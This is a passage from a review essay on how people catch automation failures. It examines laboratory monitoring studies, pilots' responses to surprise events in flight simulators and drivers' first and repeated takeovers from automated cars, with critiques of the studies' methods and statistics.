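Workload probably matters too. All 20 students who used the radar aid detected its first failure, whereas about half of the people given three tasks in Molloy and Parasuraman's study missed theirs. The radar students had only one task, and people in the other experiments who did nothing but monitor also performed well. With no competing task, a first failure may delay people by only a few seconds. But the radar aid first failed before the 20-minute point at which Parasuraman and colleagues saw detection fall,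 so timing could explain some of the difference.

This reconciliation is tentative because none of these experiments varied both spacing and workload. Researchers could test it by giving busy participants two identical failures, ten seconds apart in one group and an hour apart in another. If it is correct, the second response should be worse than the first in the ten-second group and better in the one-hour group.

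A simulator session that packs failures very close together may understate how well people would handle an isolated one, which is the opposite of the usual worry about simulators. The laboratory evidence supports a first-failure effect mainly for people who have other things to do and enough time between failures to recover. Many highway drivers fit this description, but the evidence does not support the broader claim that people always handle the first failure worst.

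### When reliability slips without a warning

The experiments so far all involve a distinct failure that a person either catches or misses. Automation can also get gradually or slightly worse, so no single error reveals the change. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much worse it has to get before people notice.

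Their 60 participants inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In training they learned how often the aid was right, either 75% or 90% of the time. Over 100 further trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the aid's decisions and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become less reliable overall.

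Tan and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability that a participant had pressed the button by a given trial:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*α* + *β* × loss)))

Here *α* sets how readily people report a failure when nothing has changed, and *β* is how strongly they respond to each percentage point of lost reliability. Half of them have reported a failure when the loss reaches −*α*/*β*. After 100 trials, that threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the aid that started at 90%, so people needed to see a bigger decline in the more reliable aid before they reported a failure.

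On its own, this could suggest that good automation makes people less perceptive. Putting the published values of *α* and *β* into the formula gives a more complicated picture of a typical participant after 100 trials:

| Actual loss of reliability | Chance of reporting a failure, 75% start | Chance of reporting a failure, 90% start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

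Almost a third of people using the less reliable aid would report a decline that never happened. False reports were much rarer with the more reliable aid, and large declines were just as easy to detect. Good past performance made people slower to conclude that a few errors meant anything. The evidence was nevertheless clearer for the more reliable aid, because an increase from 10 errors in 100 to 15 stands out more from chance variation than an increase from 25 to 30.

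Time also made a large difference. By the same formula, about 14% of people would have reported even a 10-point loss with either aid after only 20 trials. An operator may therefore see several errors from a system that has become worse and still treat each one as bad luck.

These participants were asked to look for a decline, and one occurred in 8 of the 12 scenarios each of them completed. They also checked every decision, so they could see all of the aid's errors. A driver whose car has become slightly worse at detecting stopped vehicles would not be told to look for a decline, and would seldom find out about an error that did no harm.

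## Pilots in flight simulators: first, later and announced events

Many volunteers in the laboratory experiments were students who had learned their task that week. Airline pilots have thousands of hours of experience and regularly rehearse emergencies in a simulator. If people handle a first failure badly only because they lack skill, pilots should have little trouble with one.

### Pooling the simulator studies

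Most flight-simulator experiments on unexpected events are small, because each pilot can be truly surprised only once. A NASA-funded team therefore searched decades of journals, conference proceedings and NASA reports for experiments they could combine. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, published the miss rates, and Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*, gave the full counts. The search turned up more than 80 studies. Of these, 34 met the team's rules, and 26 of the 34 reported usable miss rates. The main rules were:

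- The participants were pilots in a simulator or a test flight.
- Nobody had trained them for the event or hinted that it might happen.
- The event happened once per pilot, or very rarely, such as once per experimental condition.
- It had a clear onset, such as a warning light coming on, and called for a response that researchers could measure.

The team pooled the studies by adding up their counts. If pilots missed 1 event out of 5 in one study and 30 out of 50 in another, the pooled rate was 31 out of 55, so larger studies counted for more. Overall, pilots missed 32% of events, even though every event was visible to anyone looking in the right place. They missed first events much more often than later ones, but only when the event was outside the window:

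| Location of event | First events missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 80 of 161 (50%) | 92 of 406 (23%) |
| Inside the cockpit | 14 of 34 (41%) | 89 of 219 (41%) |
| Both | 94 of 195 (48%) | 181 of 625 (29%) |

About three quarters of these events were later ones. The overall miss rate of 32% is 16 percentage points too low as an estimate of how often pilots miss their first event.

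Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots were less surprised by the first event in the cockpit because, in real flying, they see unusual instrument readings more often than obstacles outside. That could explain why pilots missed first cockpit events about as often as later ones, but not why they still missed 41% of the later ones. Wickens and colleagues found the result somewhat surprising and suspected that the studies differed in other ways. There were also only 34 first events in the cockpit, and by a simple calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between first and later cockpit events runs from about −17 to +18 percentage points. The data therefore don't rule out a sizable first-event effect.

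### Does the gap survive scrutiny?

The largest problem is that more of the first-event studies used the "highway-in-the-sky" display, which draws pilots' eyes away from the window. Pilots missed 50 of 91 first events outside the window (55%) when they had the display, and 19 of 58 (33%) when they didn't.

If the later events came mostly from flights without the display, it is fairer to compare 33% with 23%. This reduces the gap from 27 percentage points to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 23. The comparison may understate the first-failure effect, because some of the later events could have come from flights with the display. Removing those would probably lower the 23% and widen the gap again.

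Pilots flying with a head-up display, which projects flight information onto their view through the window, missed 19 of 51 first events (37%) and 47 of 118 later ones (40%). Hardly any of these flights also had the highway display. There was no sign of a first-event effect, but the numbers are again too small to rule one out.

A less damaging problem is that the team's chi-square tests treated every event as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. One pilot can contribute several later events, and a tired pilot might miss all of them. Pilots in the same study also share the same simulator and the same kind of event. But even if the 820 events held only as much information as a third as many independent ones, the overall gap of 19 points would still have a confidence interval from about 6 to 33 points. Dependence alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the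 highway display could explain much of it.

Comparing first and later events within the same studies would avoid some of these problems. Gore and colleagues could do this for response times in only three studies. Pilots took an average of 2.62 seconds to respond to the first event and 1.50 seconds for later ones. The direction of the difference fits the first-failure effect, but with three studies it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.25).

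Most of the events were also not automation failures. They included an aircraft on the runway, a radio tower in the flight path and a severe weather alert. A pilot who misses an aircraft on the runway has failed to notice something rare, but the automation hasn't necessarily failed. The team had only two studies that compared response times when a detection aid failed with those when there was no aid. Pilots took 7.65 seconds with the failed aid and 5.05 seconds with no aid, and this difference was not significant either. Many experiments on automation complacency didn't meet the team's rules for including studies.

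Many of the studies, especially those with the highway display, put one pilot alone in the cockpit. An airliner has two, and if each independently missed 48% of first events, both would miss 23% of them. The real figure is probably higher, because the same display or task can distract both pilots at once.

It is not certain that pilots do worse in real flight than in simulators. Gore and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Newman and Anderson, which noted that pilots in simulators failed to see intruding aircraft, while pilots in flight appeared to detect traffic earlier. Perhaps pilots look out of the window less carefully in a simulator because there is no risk of collision. Gore and colleagues also considered using accident reports, but in nearly all the relevant reports the pilots had eventually noticed the problem, and the reports seldom allowed a reliable estimate of when.

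The pooled studies are good evidence that qualified pilots miss many clear but unexpected events. They are weaker evidence that an event is harder to catch because it is the first, and they hardly test whether this is true of automation failures.

### Having seen an event and having been warned of one

Hooey and colleagues treat the later events as ones of which pilots had "some forewarning". They suggest that training and displays could lower the miss rate by reminding pilots of possible hazards, such as runways that other aircraft are known to stray onto. But the team had excluded studies that cued pilots to the event. Pilots facing a later event differed in that they had already been through an earlier one.

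A reminder prepares a pilot differently from an earlier event. It gives no practice, but it may make clear exactly what to look for and where. Reminders may well work, since instructions alone changed how well people detected a failure in the air traffic control experiment by Bowden and colleagues. But the difference in performance between first and later events can't be used to estimate how well reminders work.

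The same passage wrongly gives 27% as the miss rate for "forewarned" events outside the window. The miss rate was 23%, and 27 is the gap in percentage points.

Gore and colleagues made a more serious slip when they turned the results into inputs for MIDAS, a NASA computer model of human operators. Their formula is

*P*(miss a truly surprising event) = *P*(miss an expected event) − 0.12

The minus sign means that surprise makes pilots less likely to miss an event, which is the opposite of what the team found. The 0.12 doesn't match the measured gap of 0.19 either. If the miss rate for later events is 29%, the formula gives 17% for first events, but the observed rate was 48%. A safety analyst who copied the formula would assume that pilots notice about five in six first events, although in the simulators they noticed about half. The report's formula for noticing time correctly increases the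 time for a truly surprising event, multiplying it by 1.70.

### The same emergency, with and without notice

Experiments that give the same pilots the same event both announced and unannounced avoid the need to compare different studies. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) came close to this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, which tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. The events were an aerodynamic stall, low-altitude wind shear and an engine failure on takeoff, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects*. Their measures included response times, errors, altitude loss and the percentage of successful recoveries.

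All 18 pilots responded correctly to each emergency when it matched the version in their training. They frequently struggled or made critical errors when the researchers presented the same emergencies in ways they hadn't encountered before, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the society that publishes the journal. They also took longer to respond to the unfamiliar versions.

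The perfect scores show that the pilots knew the procedures, so not knowing them can't explain the later errors. But the unfamiliar versions of the emergencies were harder to recognize as well as less expected. Geven, an airline pilot and one of the researchers, said that people have to learn to recognize an emergency in its various forms, and that standard drills don't give them the chance. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how well pilots would handle a familiar emergency that came unannounced.

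Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, kept the emergency the same. They also criticized the earlier experiment for not reporting any check that the pilots had been surprised. Their participants were 20 working airline pilots averaging almost 7,000 flying hours. The emergency was a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down, even though the aircraft may already be sinking.

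The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers briefed the pilots on the FAA's recovery procedure. The pilots then practiced recovering from eight upsets, four of which were stalls, and repeated the last one until they got it right.
2. In the announced test, the pilots knew that a stall would come when they crossed a landmark after three minutes.
3. In the surprise test, the pilots believed that they had moved on to a separate experiment about spatial disorientation. The stall came about five seconds before the landmark, while they were looking down to rate how sick they felt.
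4. Half of the pilots did the announced test first, and half did the surprise test first.

The stall was identical in both tests. A strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator adjusted the trim to raise the nose. The researchers then scored the flight data against four criteria based on the FAA procedure:

| Criterion | Pilots who met it, announced | Pilots who met it, surprise |
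|---|---|---|
| Disengage the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down before making strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Respond properly to the stall warning and avoid setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and no pilot met more of the criteria in the surprise test than in the announced one. Pilots took an average of 4.12 seconds to make their first control input when surprised, compared with 2.02 seconds when the event was announced. The deception worked, as pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the surprise test and 1.4 in the announced one.

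Since every pilot had just practiced, and the order of the tests was balanced, lack of practice can't explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence so far that expectancy affects what trained people do as well as what they notice. The pilots had already dealt with several stalls that day, so the surprise stall was not a first event. It caught them unprepared because they thought that part of the session was over. Participants in an experiment may handle later failures better only while they believe another one could come.

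The size of the effect is less certain, because Landman and colleagues also distracted the pilots. The pilots probably spent some of the extra two seconds looking back at the instruments. The delay may also have affected the other scores, because the simulated aircraft dropped one wing if the pilot didn't stop the stall in time, so slower pilots had a harder recovery. One pilot who met every criterion in the announced test failed two in the surprise test, by responding late to the stall warning and by rolling hard to correct a bank while pushing the nose down. Distraction is realistic, as some of the pilots remarked, but a test with the distraction and no surprise would have shown how much each contributed.

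### Which skills hold up

The pilots kept good basic control of the aircraft. All 20 recovered in both tests, and none came close to a critical safety limit. Once they started responding, they took about 22 seconds to stop the descent, whether or not they had expected the stall. The average loss of altitude rose only from 1,508 to 1,693 feet. Surprise mostly affected how soon they started responding and whether they did things in the right order.

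Casner (2014) similarly reported, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, that pilots who use automation keep their instrument-scanning and aircraft-control skills reasonably well. Whether they keep the cognitive skills needed for manual flying may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. A pilot could therefore still be able to fly by hand but be slow to work out what the situation requires.

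Surprise doesn't explain every departure from procedure. In one scenario of a study for the FAA, *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the stall recovery procedure they had been briefed on, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. But half of the pilots tested by Landman and colleagues failed the criterion for handling the stall warning even when they knew the stall was coming. Without an announced version for comparison, it is hard to say how much surprise worsens performance. Landman and colleagues also acknowledge that their short practice session didn't make the pilots fully proficient, and that full proficiency might protect against surprise.

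Poor procedure can still be fatal. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (2025) describes the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in New York State, in which the crew responded to an unexpected stall by pulling back when they should have pushed the nose down.

That study of trainee pilots argues for distinguishing unexpected events by urgency, which matters when researchers pool response times. In Gore and colleagues' data, pilots took an average of about 5 seconds to respond to highly critical events, such as engine failures, and about 14 seconds for less critical ones, such as autopilot malfunctions. The times varied so much that the difference was not significant, but an average across both kinds would describe neither very well.

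### Startle, surprise and training

A loud or threatening event can startle pilots as well as surprise them, and the two responses are easy to confuse. The pilots in the stall experiment reported more startle and more surprise in the surprise test. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by having 26 professional pilots fly eight scenarios in a motion-based simulator. A display that went blank was meant to surprise the pilots without startling them, a lightning strike in forecast thunderstorms to startle them without surprising them much, and heavy cargo that broke loose with a loud scraping noise to do both.

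During each flight, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Pilots who reported being more startled responded more slowly to the numbers. Chen and colleagues found no significant link between surprise and response speed.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the stall experiment, because the two experiments measured different things. The number task measures how much attention a pilot has to spare while dealing with an event, not whether the pilot noticed the event promptly or chose the right response. The pilots also flew eight scenarios in a row, so they had good reason to expect that something would happen, even though the researchers added extra blocks of numbers to disguise when. Chen and colleagues call for more realistic ways to induce surprise in research and training.

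The practical question for safety arguments is whether training can make people less vulnerable to unexpected events. Some simulator evidence suggests that pilots who practice with varied and unpredictable scenarios cope better with unexpected situations afterwards. After the 747 experiment, Casner likewise recommended that instructors vary the emergencies and sometimes surprise pilots.

Details of the training also seem to matter. Landman (2023) compared pilots who brought on a stall themselves, and so felt it develop, with pilots who started from a paused stall and had to recover at once. In a later surprise test, the pilots who had felt the stall develop pushed the nose down less aggressively but reported more time pressure. They were also somewhat better at recognizing the signs of a stall, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

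Such tests don't establish how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to real flights. *Recovery from startle and surprise* notes that researchers had tested recovery methods only in simulators, and reports a survey of airline pilots intended to help fill that gap. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (2026) aimed to identify which events pilots find most unexpected. This could help researchers choose better events for their experiments, since a stall that pilots rehearse every year may surprise them less than an event they have never rehearsed.

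### From the cockpit to the car

Researchers can use pilots to study surprise in people who have shown that they know what to do. When an ordinary driver mishandles a first takeover, it is often unclear whether the driver was surprised or had never learned to take over. The 747 pilots had perfect scores on the familiar versions of their emergencies, and the pilots in the stall experiment had practiced minutes earlier. Their difficulties suggest that training drivers to take over would not be enough to make results from announced takeovers apply on the road.

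Experiments with drivers can show how people respond to failures when they haven't been trained for them. Pilots associate simulators with emergencies, so they may be on their guard before an experiment begins. Drivers are also easier to recruit in large numbers, which matters because each person can experience only one first failure.

Pilots' success rates are also a poor guide to drivers' because the pilots had more time to recover. The surprised pilots started to respond about two seconds later than they did when they expected the stall, but they still had enough altitude to recover. A car at 70 mph travels more than 200 feet in two seconds. In the Philadelphia crash, where the driver had about 5 seconds before hitting a stopped car, a first response after 4.1 seconds would have left less than a second to brake or steer.

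## Drivers in simulators: first and repeated takeovers

Many drivers have never had to take over from an automated car, so researchers can use a simulator to watch their first takeover. Many experiments then have the same drivers take over again. Drivers usually respond faster the second time, by roughly half a second to a second on average. They also tend to steer and brake more gently, but there is much less evidence on whether they crash less often.

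### The standard experiment

Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), set the pattern for many later studies. They wanted to know how early a car must alert a driver who is not watching the road, and they tested 32 BMW employees in a simulator with a full-size car on a moving base. The experiment went as follows:

1. In a practice drive, the participants drove by hand, learned to turn the automation on and off, and got to know the takeover request, which was a tone with an icon on the instrument panel.
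2. They then rode along a three-lane freeway at up to 120 km/h (75 mph) with the automation on. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and that they did not need to watch it unless it asked them to take over.
3. Every so often they spent 30 seconds on a visually demanding task, on either a tablet or a screen in the center console.
4. After about 14 minutes, while they were busy with the task, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the right lane. The takeover request sounded at the same moment.
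5. Half of the drivers had a time budget of 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had 7 seconds. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty.

A separate group drove the same route by hand and came upon the same crash without any warning sound.

An eye tracker recorded when the drivers with automation looked up from the task, at the road and into the mirrors, and the simulator recorded when they touched the wheel. Takeover time ended at the first deliberate control action, which Gold and colleagues defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They treated anything smaller as steadying the car. They judged takeover quality by whether drivers checked for other traffic before changing lanes and by how hard the car braked or swerved.

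| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers with less time acted sooner but did not drive better. With either time budget, peak acceleration was two to three times as high as for people who had been driving all along. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot. A short takeover time can therefore mean that the driver was well prepared or only in a hurry.

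Gold and colleagues gave each driver only one takeover to keep learning effects out of the results. These were first takeovers, although the practice drive had given the drivers some forewarning. The experiment therefore can't show whether the drivers would have improved on a second takeover.

### How much faster the second takeover is

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. In the studies that compared a first takeover with a second, drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time.

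This is a large effect by the standards of the field. Holding a device such as a tablet slowed drivers by 1.33 seconds, and drivers were 0.58 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one.

Only one of the paper's three methods of analysis tested the benefit of an earlier takeover, although the abstract lists it among the results that all three showed. That method compared pairs of conditions within the same study. The other two used 18 variables to look for patterns across studies, and the number of earlier takeovers was not one of them. The one-second figure rests on between 6 and 17 studies, because no comparison used more than 17 and the test could not give a significant result with fewer than 6.

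The lack of a comparison across studies is not a great loss, because such comparisons can mislead. Takeover times averaged 2.75 seconds in studies with a takeover request and 2.40 seconds in studies without one, but this doesn't show that requests slow drivers down, because the studies without a request more often concerned partial automation, where drivers are already supposed to be watching the road. Laboratories also differ in what they count as the first control action, which matters much less when the first and repeated takeovers come from the same laboratory.

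The overall mean of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for a first takeover. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the averages include second, third or later takeovers.

Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, estimated how the gain builds up over many takeovers. This doctoral thesis pooled 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments and fitted a formula that includes the time budget, the traffic, the driver's age and the number of takeovers so far. For the *n*th takeover, the time saved compared with the first is

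0.630 × ln(*n*) seconds

The second takeover is therefore 0.44 seconds faster than the first, the third 0.69 seconds faster, and the tenth 1.45 seconds faster. Each doubling of *n* shortens the takeover time by another 0.44 seconds.

This is less than half the gain Zhang and colleagues found for the second takeover. One possible reason is that Gold fitted a logarithmic curve to drivers with very different amounts of practice, so it may not closely match the change from the first takeover to the second. In one experiment, the drivers were on their 9th to 20th takeover because of extra training. Experiments with more repetition also tended to have shorter time budgets, which speed people up anyway, and Gold warns that the real effect of repetition may be smaller than the formula indicates.

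*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (Gold, Happee and Bengler, 2017) is a similar analysis, also of 753 takeovers. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, time budget, traffic density and repetition were significant predictors of takeover time, while the driver's age, the lane and the demands of the other task had only minor effects. The two analyses have the same number of takeovers and the same lead researcher, so they are not independent evidence.

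### Faster without being rougher

A faster second takeover would be no comfort if drivers were only acting more hastily. Gold's formulas for acceleration can help to rule this out, because hurry and experience should have opposite effects on how roughly people drive. The following table uses the published coefficients to compare a shorter time budget with more experience:

| Change | Takeover time | Peak sideways acceleration | Peak braking |
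|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget one second shorter | 0.38 s faster | 0.21 m/s² higher | 1.37 m/s² harder |
| Second takeover instead of first | 0.44 s faster | 0.24 m/s² lower | 0.85 m/s² gentler |
| Tenth takeover instead of first | 1.45 s faster | 0.79 m/s² lower | 2.82 m/s² gentler |

Drivers take over faster when they have a shorter time budget or more experience, but they drive more roughly with a shorter budget and more smoothly with experience. Drivers on a later takeover therefore seem to handle the situation better. The formulas account for only about a third of the variation in takeover time and a fifth of the variation in sideways acceleration, and much of the rest comes from differences between individual drivers.

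The bigger problem is that in all six experiments, the takeover happened because crashed vehicles were blocking the driver's lane. Someone who has seen this twice may know what to do the third time without having become better at takeovers in general. As in Sanchez's farm-vehicle experiment, experience with one kind of problem may not help with another, so the gains from repeating one scenario may not predict well how drivers would handle a different one.

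Repetition can also distort experiments on other questions. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers take over six times, three for a pedestrian who walked into the road and three for a stationary crashed vehicle. Drivers took about 15 seconds from their first control action to get clear of the pedestrian, and 6.5 seconds less to get clear of the crashed vehicle. Azimi and colleagues concluded that the type of hazard mattered more than whether the driver had been chatting or doing a memory task beforehand.

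But the pedestrian consistently came earlier in the session. Azimi and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have been more vigilant or better prepared by the time they met the crashed vehicle. I doubt this explains the whole difference, because a moving pedestrian is harder to predict than a stationary obstacle, but the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of hazard type.

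 Shuffling the order of the hazards would have spread any learning evenly between them.

### Describing a takeover or practicing one

Drivers could be slow in their first takeover because they don't know what to expect or because they have never practiced. The 2017 experiment by Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems offers some evidence on which matters more. Before using conditional automation in a simulator, drivers were given a description of takeover requests, the experience of one, both, or neither. All of them then went through two takeovers.

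The introductions helped more at the first takeover than at the second, as we would expect if drivers learn from the first takeover much of what an introduction would teach them. Hergeth and colleagues also noted that most earlier experiments had included some training with takeover requests, which might have hidden part of any first-failure effect.

Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) give more detail on those results in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*. The description improved the first takeover more than the experience did. Drivers with no introduction, and drivers who had only experienced a request, also came significantly closer to a collision at the first takeover than at the second.

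This counts against lack of practice as the main cause, because drivers who had already been through a request still did worse the first time. But a description can explain what the signal means and how to respond, as well as make people expect a takeover. And a brief experience may be too little practice.

Ebnali and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 84 people, most of them young, in four groups of 21. One group had no introduction. The other three spent about an hour on the same material in different forms. In the test drive, participants watched a nature documentary until the car asked them to take over, with a time budget of 10 seconds. The table gives their results at the first critical takeover, when a vehicle was blocking the lane, and their scores on a test of what they knew about the automation:

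| Introduction | Average takeover time | Standard deviation | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 s | 2.23 s | 32% |
| Text and video | 3.72 s | 1.35 s | 46% |
| Virtual reality with a game controller | 2.94 s | 0.53 s | 63% |
| Virtual reality with a steering wheel and pedals | 2.83 s | 0.95 s | 66% |

By the second takeover, the groups no longer differed significantly. Drivers who had received no introduction or only the video were significantly faster by the third takeover. The virtual-reality groups did not improve significantly, probably because they had already made their early takeovers in the headset.

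Here, practice together with a description worked better than a description alone. Of the two virtual-reality groups, the one with the game controller had never practiced taking hold of a wheel or pressing a pedal, yet it was about as fast as the group that had. So practice probably saved time more by helping people understand the request and decide what to do than by rehearsing the movement.

At the first takeover, only the people who had practiced with a wheel and pedals held a steadier position in the lane than the others, and this advantage disappeared after the second critical takeover. A driver who has learned about takeovers from a video or a game controller may therefore respond sooner but still wander in the lane.

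The benefit of the video is less certain than the benefit of virtual reality. The published averages and standard deviations give a saving of 0.91 seconds for the video, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 2.1 seconds. The statistics for the first takeover also imply that the comparison included only 72 people, although Ebnali and colleagues mention missing data for just three.

Neither experiment fully separates expectancy from knowledge, because any introduction to takeovers also tells people that one is likely to happen soon. A driver who gets the same lesson at a dealership and first needs it eight months later may have the knowledge without expecting a takeover, and surprise slowed even Landman's well-practiced pilots.

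In both experiments, trust in the automation rose with use. In the study by Hergeth and colleagues, it rose in all four groups, and drivers with no introduction had the highest trust both before and after the drive. Among Ebnali's drivers with no introduction, it rose from 3.73 after the first set of takeovers to 5.18 after the third. These results don't support the idea that a first failure does lasting damage to trust. But neither team measured trust immediately before and after the first takeover, so they could have missed a brief drop like the one Kraus and colleagues found. Drivers may also see a timely takeover request as a sign that the car is working properly.

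### From slower takeovers to crashes

A delay of one second can matter even when the time budget is 10 seconds because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the risk of a collision depends on the slowest drivers, not on the average. They also found that the average and the standard deviation of takeover times rise together (*r* = 0.82), so a condition that slows the typical driver usually produces more very slow drivers too.

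Ebnali's results for a less urgent takeover, at a planned exit, illustrate how much this could matter. Drivers with no introduction took an average of 4.17 seconds the first time, with a standard deviation of 2.13. By the third time, the average had fallen to 2.81 seconds and the standard deviation to 0.94.

Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which is often used for response times because it has a long tail of slow responses. Suppose also that a driver who has done nothing after 8 of the 10 seconds is in trouble. Then about 1 driver in 18 would be in trouble at the first takeover, and about 1 in 2,700 at the third. The risk would fall by a factor of about 150 even though the average time fell by only a third. The exact ratio is unreliable, because a group of 21 people is far too small to confirm a figure like 1 in 2,700. Still, a safety argument that uses the average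 from repeated takeovers could underestimate the risk at a first takeover by much more than a one-second difference suggests.

Gold's data also link crashes to very late responses. Four of the six takeovers that most influenced the formula for takeover time were by drivers who acted very late and then crashed.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and argue that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. Like earlier reviews, including one by McDonald and colleagues in 2019, they find that the time budget strongly affects both takeover time and how well the takeover goes. They propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. The buffer should not be too long, because takeovers also get worse when the time budget is longer than necessary.

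A car that worked this way would need to account for whether the driver had taken over before. By Gold's formula, a prediction based on people making their tenth takeover would be almost a second and a half too short for someone making their first. That error could use up much of a first-time driver's buffer.

Direct evidence that people crash more at a first takeover is harder to find. Many studies measure the minimum time to collision, which is how close the car came to hitting something, in seconds. On this measure, the drivers in Ebnali's study who had no introduction or only the video did significantly better at the third takeover than at the first, which fits the results of Hergeth and colleagues. Gold, Happee and Bengler included repetition in their analysis of both crash probability and takeover time. But their drivers kept meeting the same kind of obstacle, so any benefit from repetition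 might not carry over to other hazards.

### When there is no takeover request

Nearly all of this evidence comes from drivers who were alerted to take over. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions with no takeover request. The delays measured at first takeovers are therefore a poor guide to how often drivers would miss a silent failure.

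De Waard and colleagues tested drivers in a simulator in 1999, using automation that failed once without warning. Half of the drivers did not retake control, and 14% retook it too late to avoid a collision. The share who did nothing is close to the share of busy volunteers who missed a single failure in Molloy and Parasuraman's laboratory study. With only one failure, the experiment can't establish a first-failure effect, but it suggests that the main danger in a first silent failure is that many people never respond, rather than that they respond a second late.

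Average takeover times do not show this danger because they leave out drivers who do not react at all, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This omission can also distort a comparison between first and later takeovers. If experience leads some drivers who did nothing the first time to respond slowly later, only their later responses count toward an average. The average takeover time could then increase even though more drivers are taking over.

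For a partial automation system such as BlueCruise, the miss rate at a first silent failure therefore matters more than the one-second gain from an earlier takeover. That gain is more relevant to conditional automation, and only when the car detects its limits in time to request a takeover.

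## How simulator study design can flatter takeover performance

De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argue in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that most takeover research bears little resemblance to real automated driving. De Winter worked on the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, and all three admit that they took part enthusiastically in takeover research for several years before they began to doubt it. Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, 96% took place in simulators, and 93% of the takeover times followed a takeover request.

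The simulator itself may matter less than how much researchers tell participants, how often the automation fails and how long the drive lasts. Some of these choices almost certainly make drivers look better at taking over than they would be on the road, but others could distort the results in either direction.

### Forewarning and frequent failures

Forewarning and repeated failures both raise drivers' expectancy, but researchers can have good reasons for using them. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, tested whether drivers handle a failure better when they can see it coming. The 36 drivers, aged 25 to 30, rode in a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed, and they could earn money on a word-matching task at the same time. The car failed in one of two ways:

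- In a predictable failure, it followed the line at the edge of the road into a turning lane at an intersection. Hopkins had taught the drivers that it might do this, and had quizzed them on it.
- In an unpredictable failure, it veered to the right on a straight road for no visible reason.

With no warning display, drivers put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds sooner on average when failures were predictable. They had learned what to look for, so we would expect this if knowing a system's limits makes people watch for them.

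Before the test drives, every driver did a six-minute practice drive that included one of each of the two types of failure. The drivers believed this was already part of the experiment. Hopkins included it to keep the confusion or shock of a first encounter out of the results. This makes the comparison between the two types cleaner, but it also removes much of any first-failure effect. The car then failed twice in each six-minute test drive, or 20 times an hour, and the drivers covered each test road twice.

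Almost none of the drivers were holding the wheel when an unpredictable failure began, but their hands reached it within about a second on average. In *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system* (De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, 1999), each of the 20 drivers experienced only one failure, and half never took over. Differences in preparation probably explain some of the contrast. The failures also differed, and a car that swerves off a straight road is much harder to ignore than one that gets too close to the vehicle ahead.

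### Short sessions and tired drivers

Boredom, sleepiness and complacency take time to develop. De Winter and colleagues found a median driving time of 36 minutes, including practice, across 91 of the studies. That isn't much longer than the roughly 20 minutes complacency took to appear in the laboratory experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. The San Antonio driver had driven his car nearly 12,000 miles, which is about 300 hours at an average of 40 mph.

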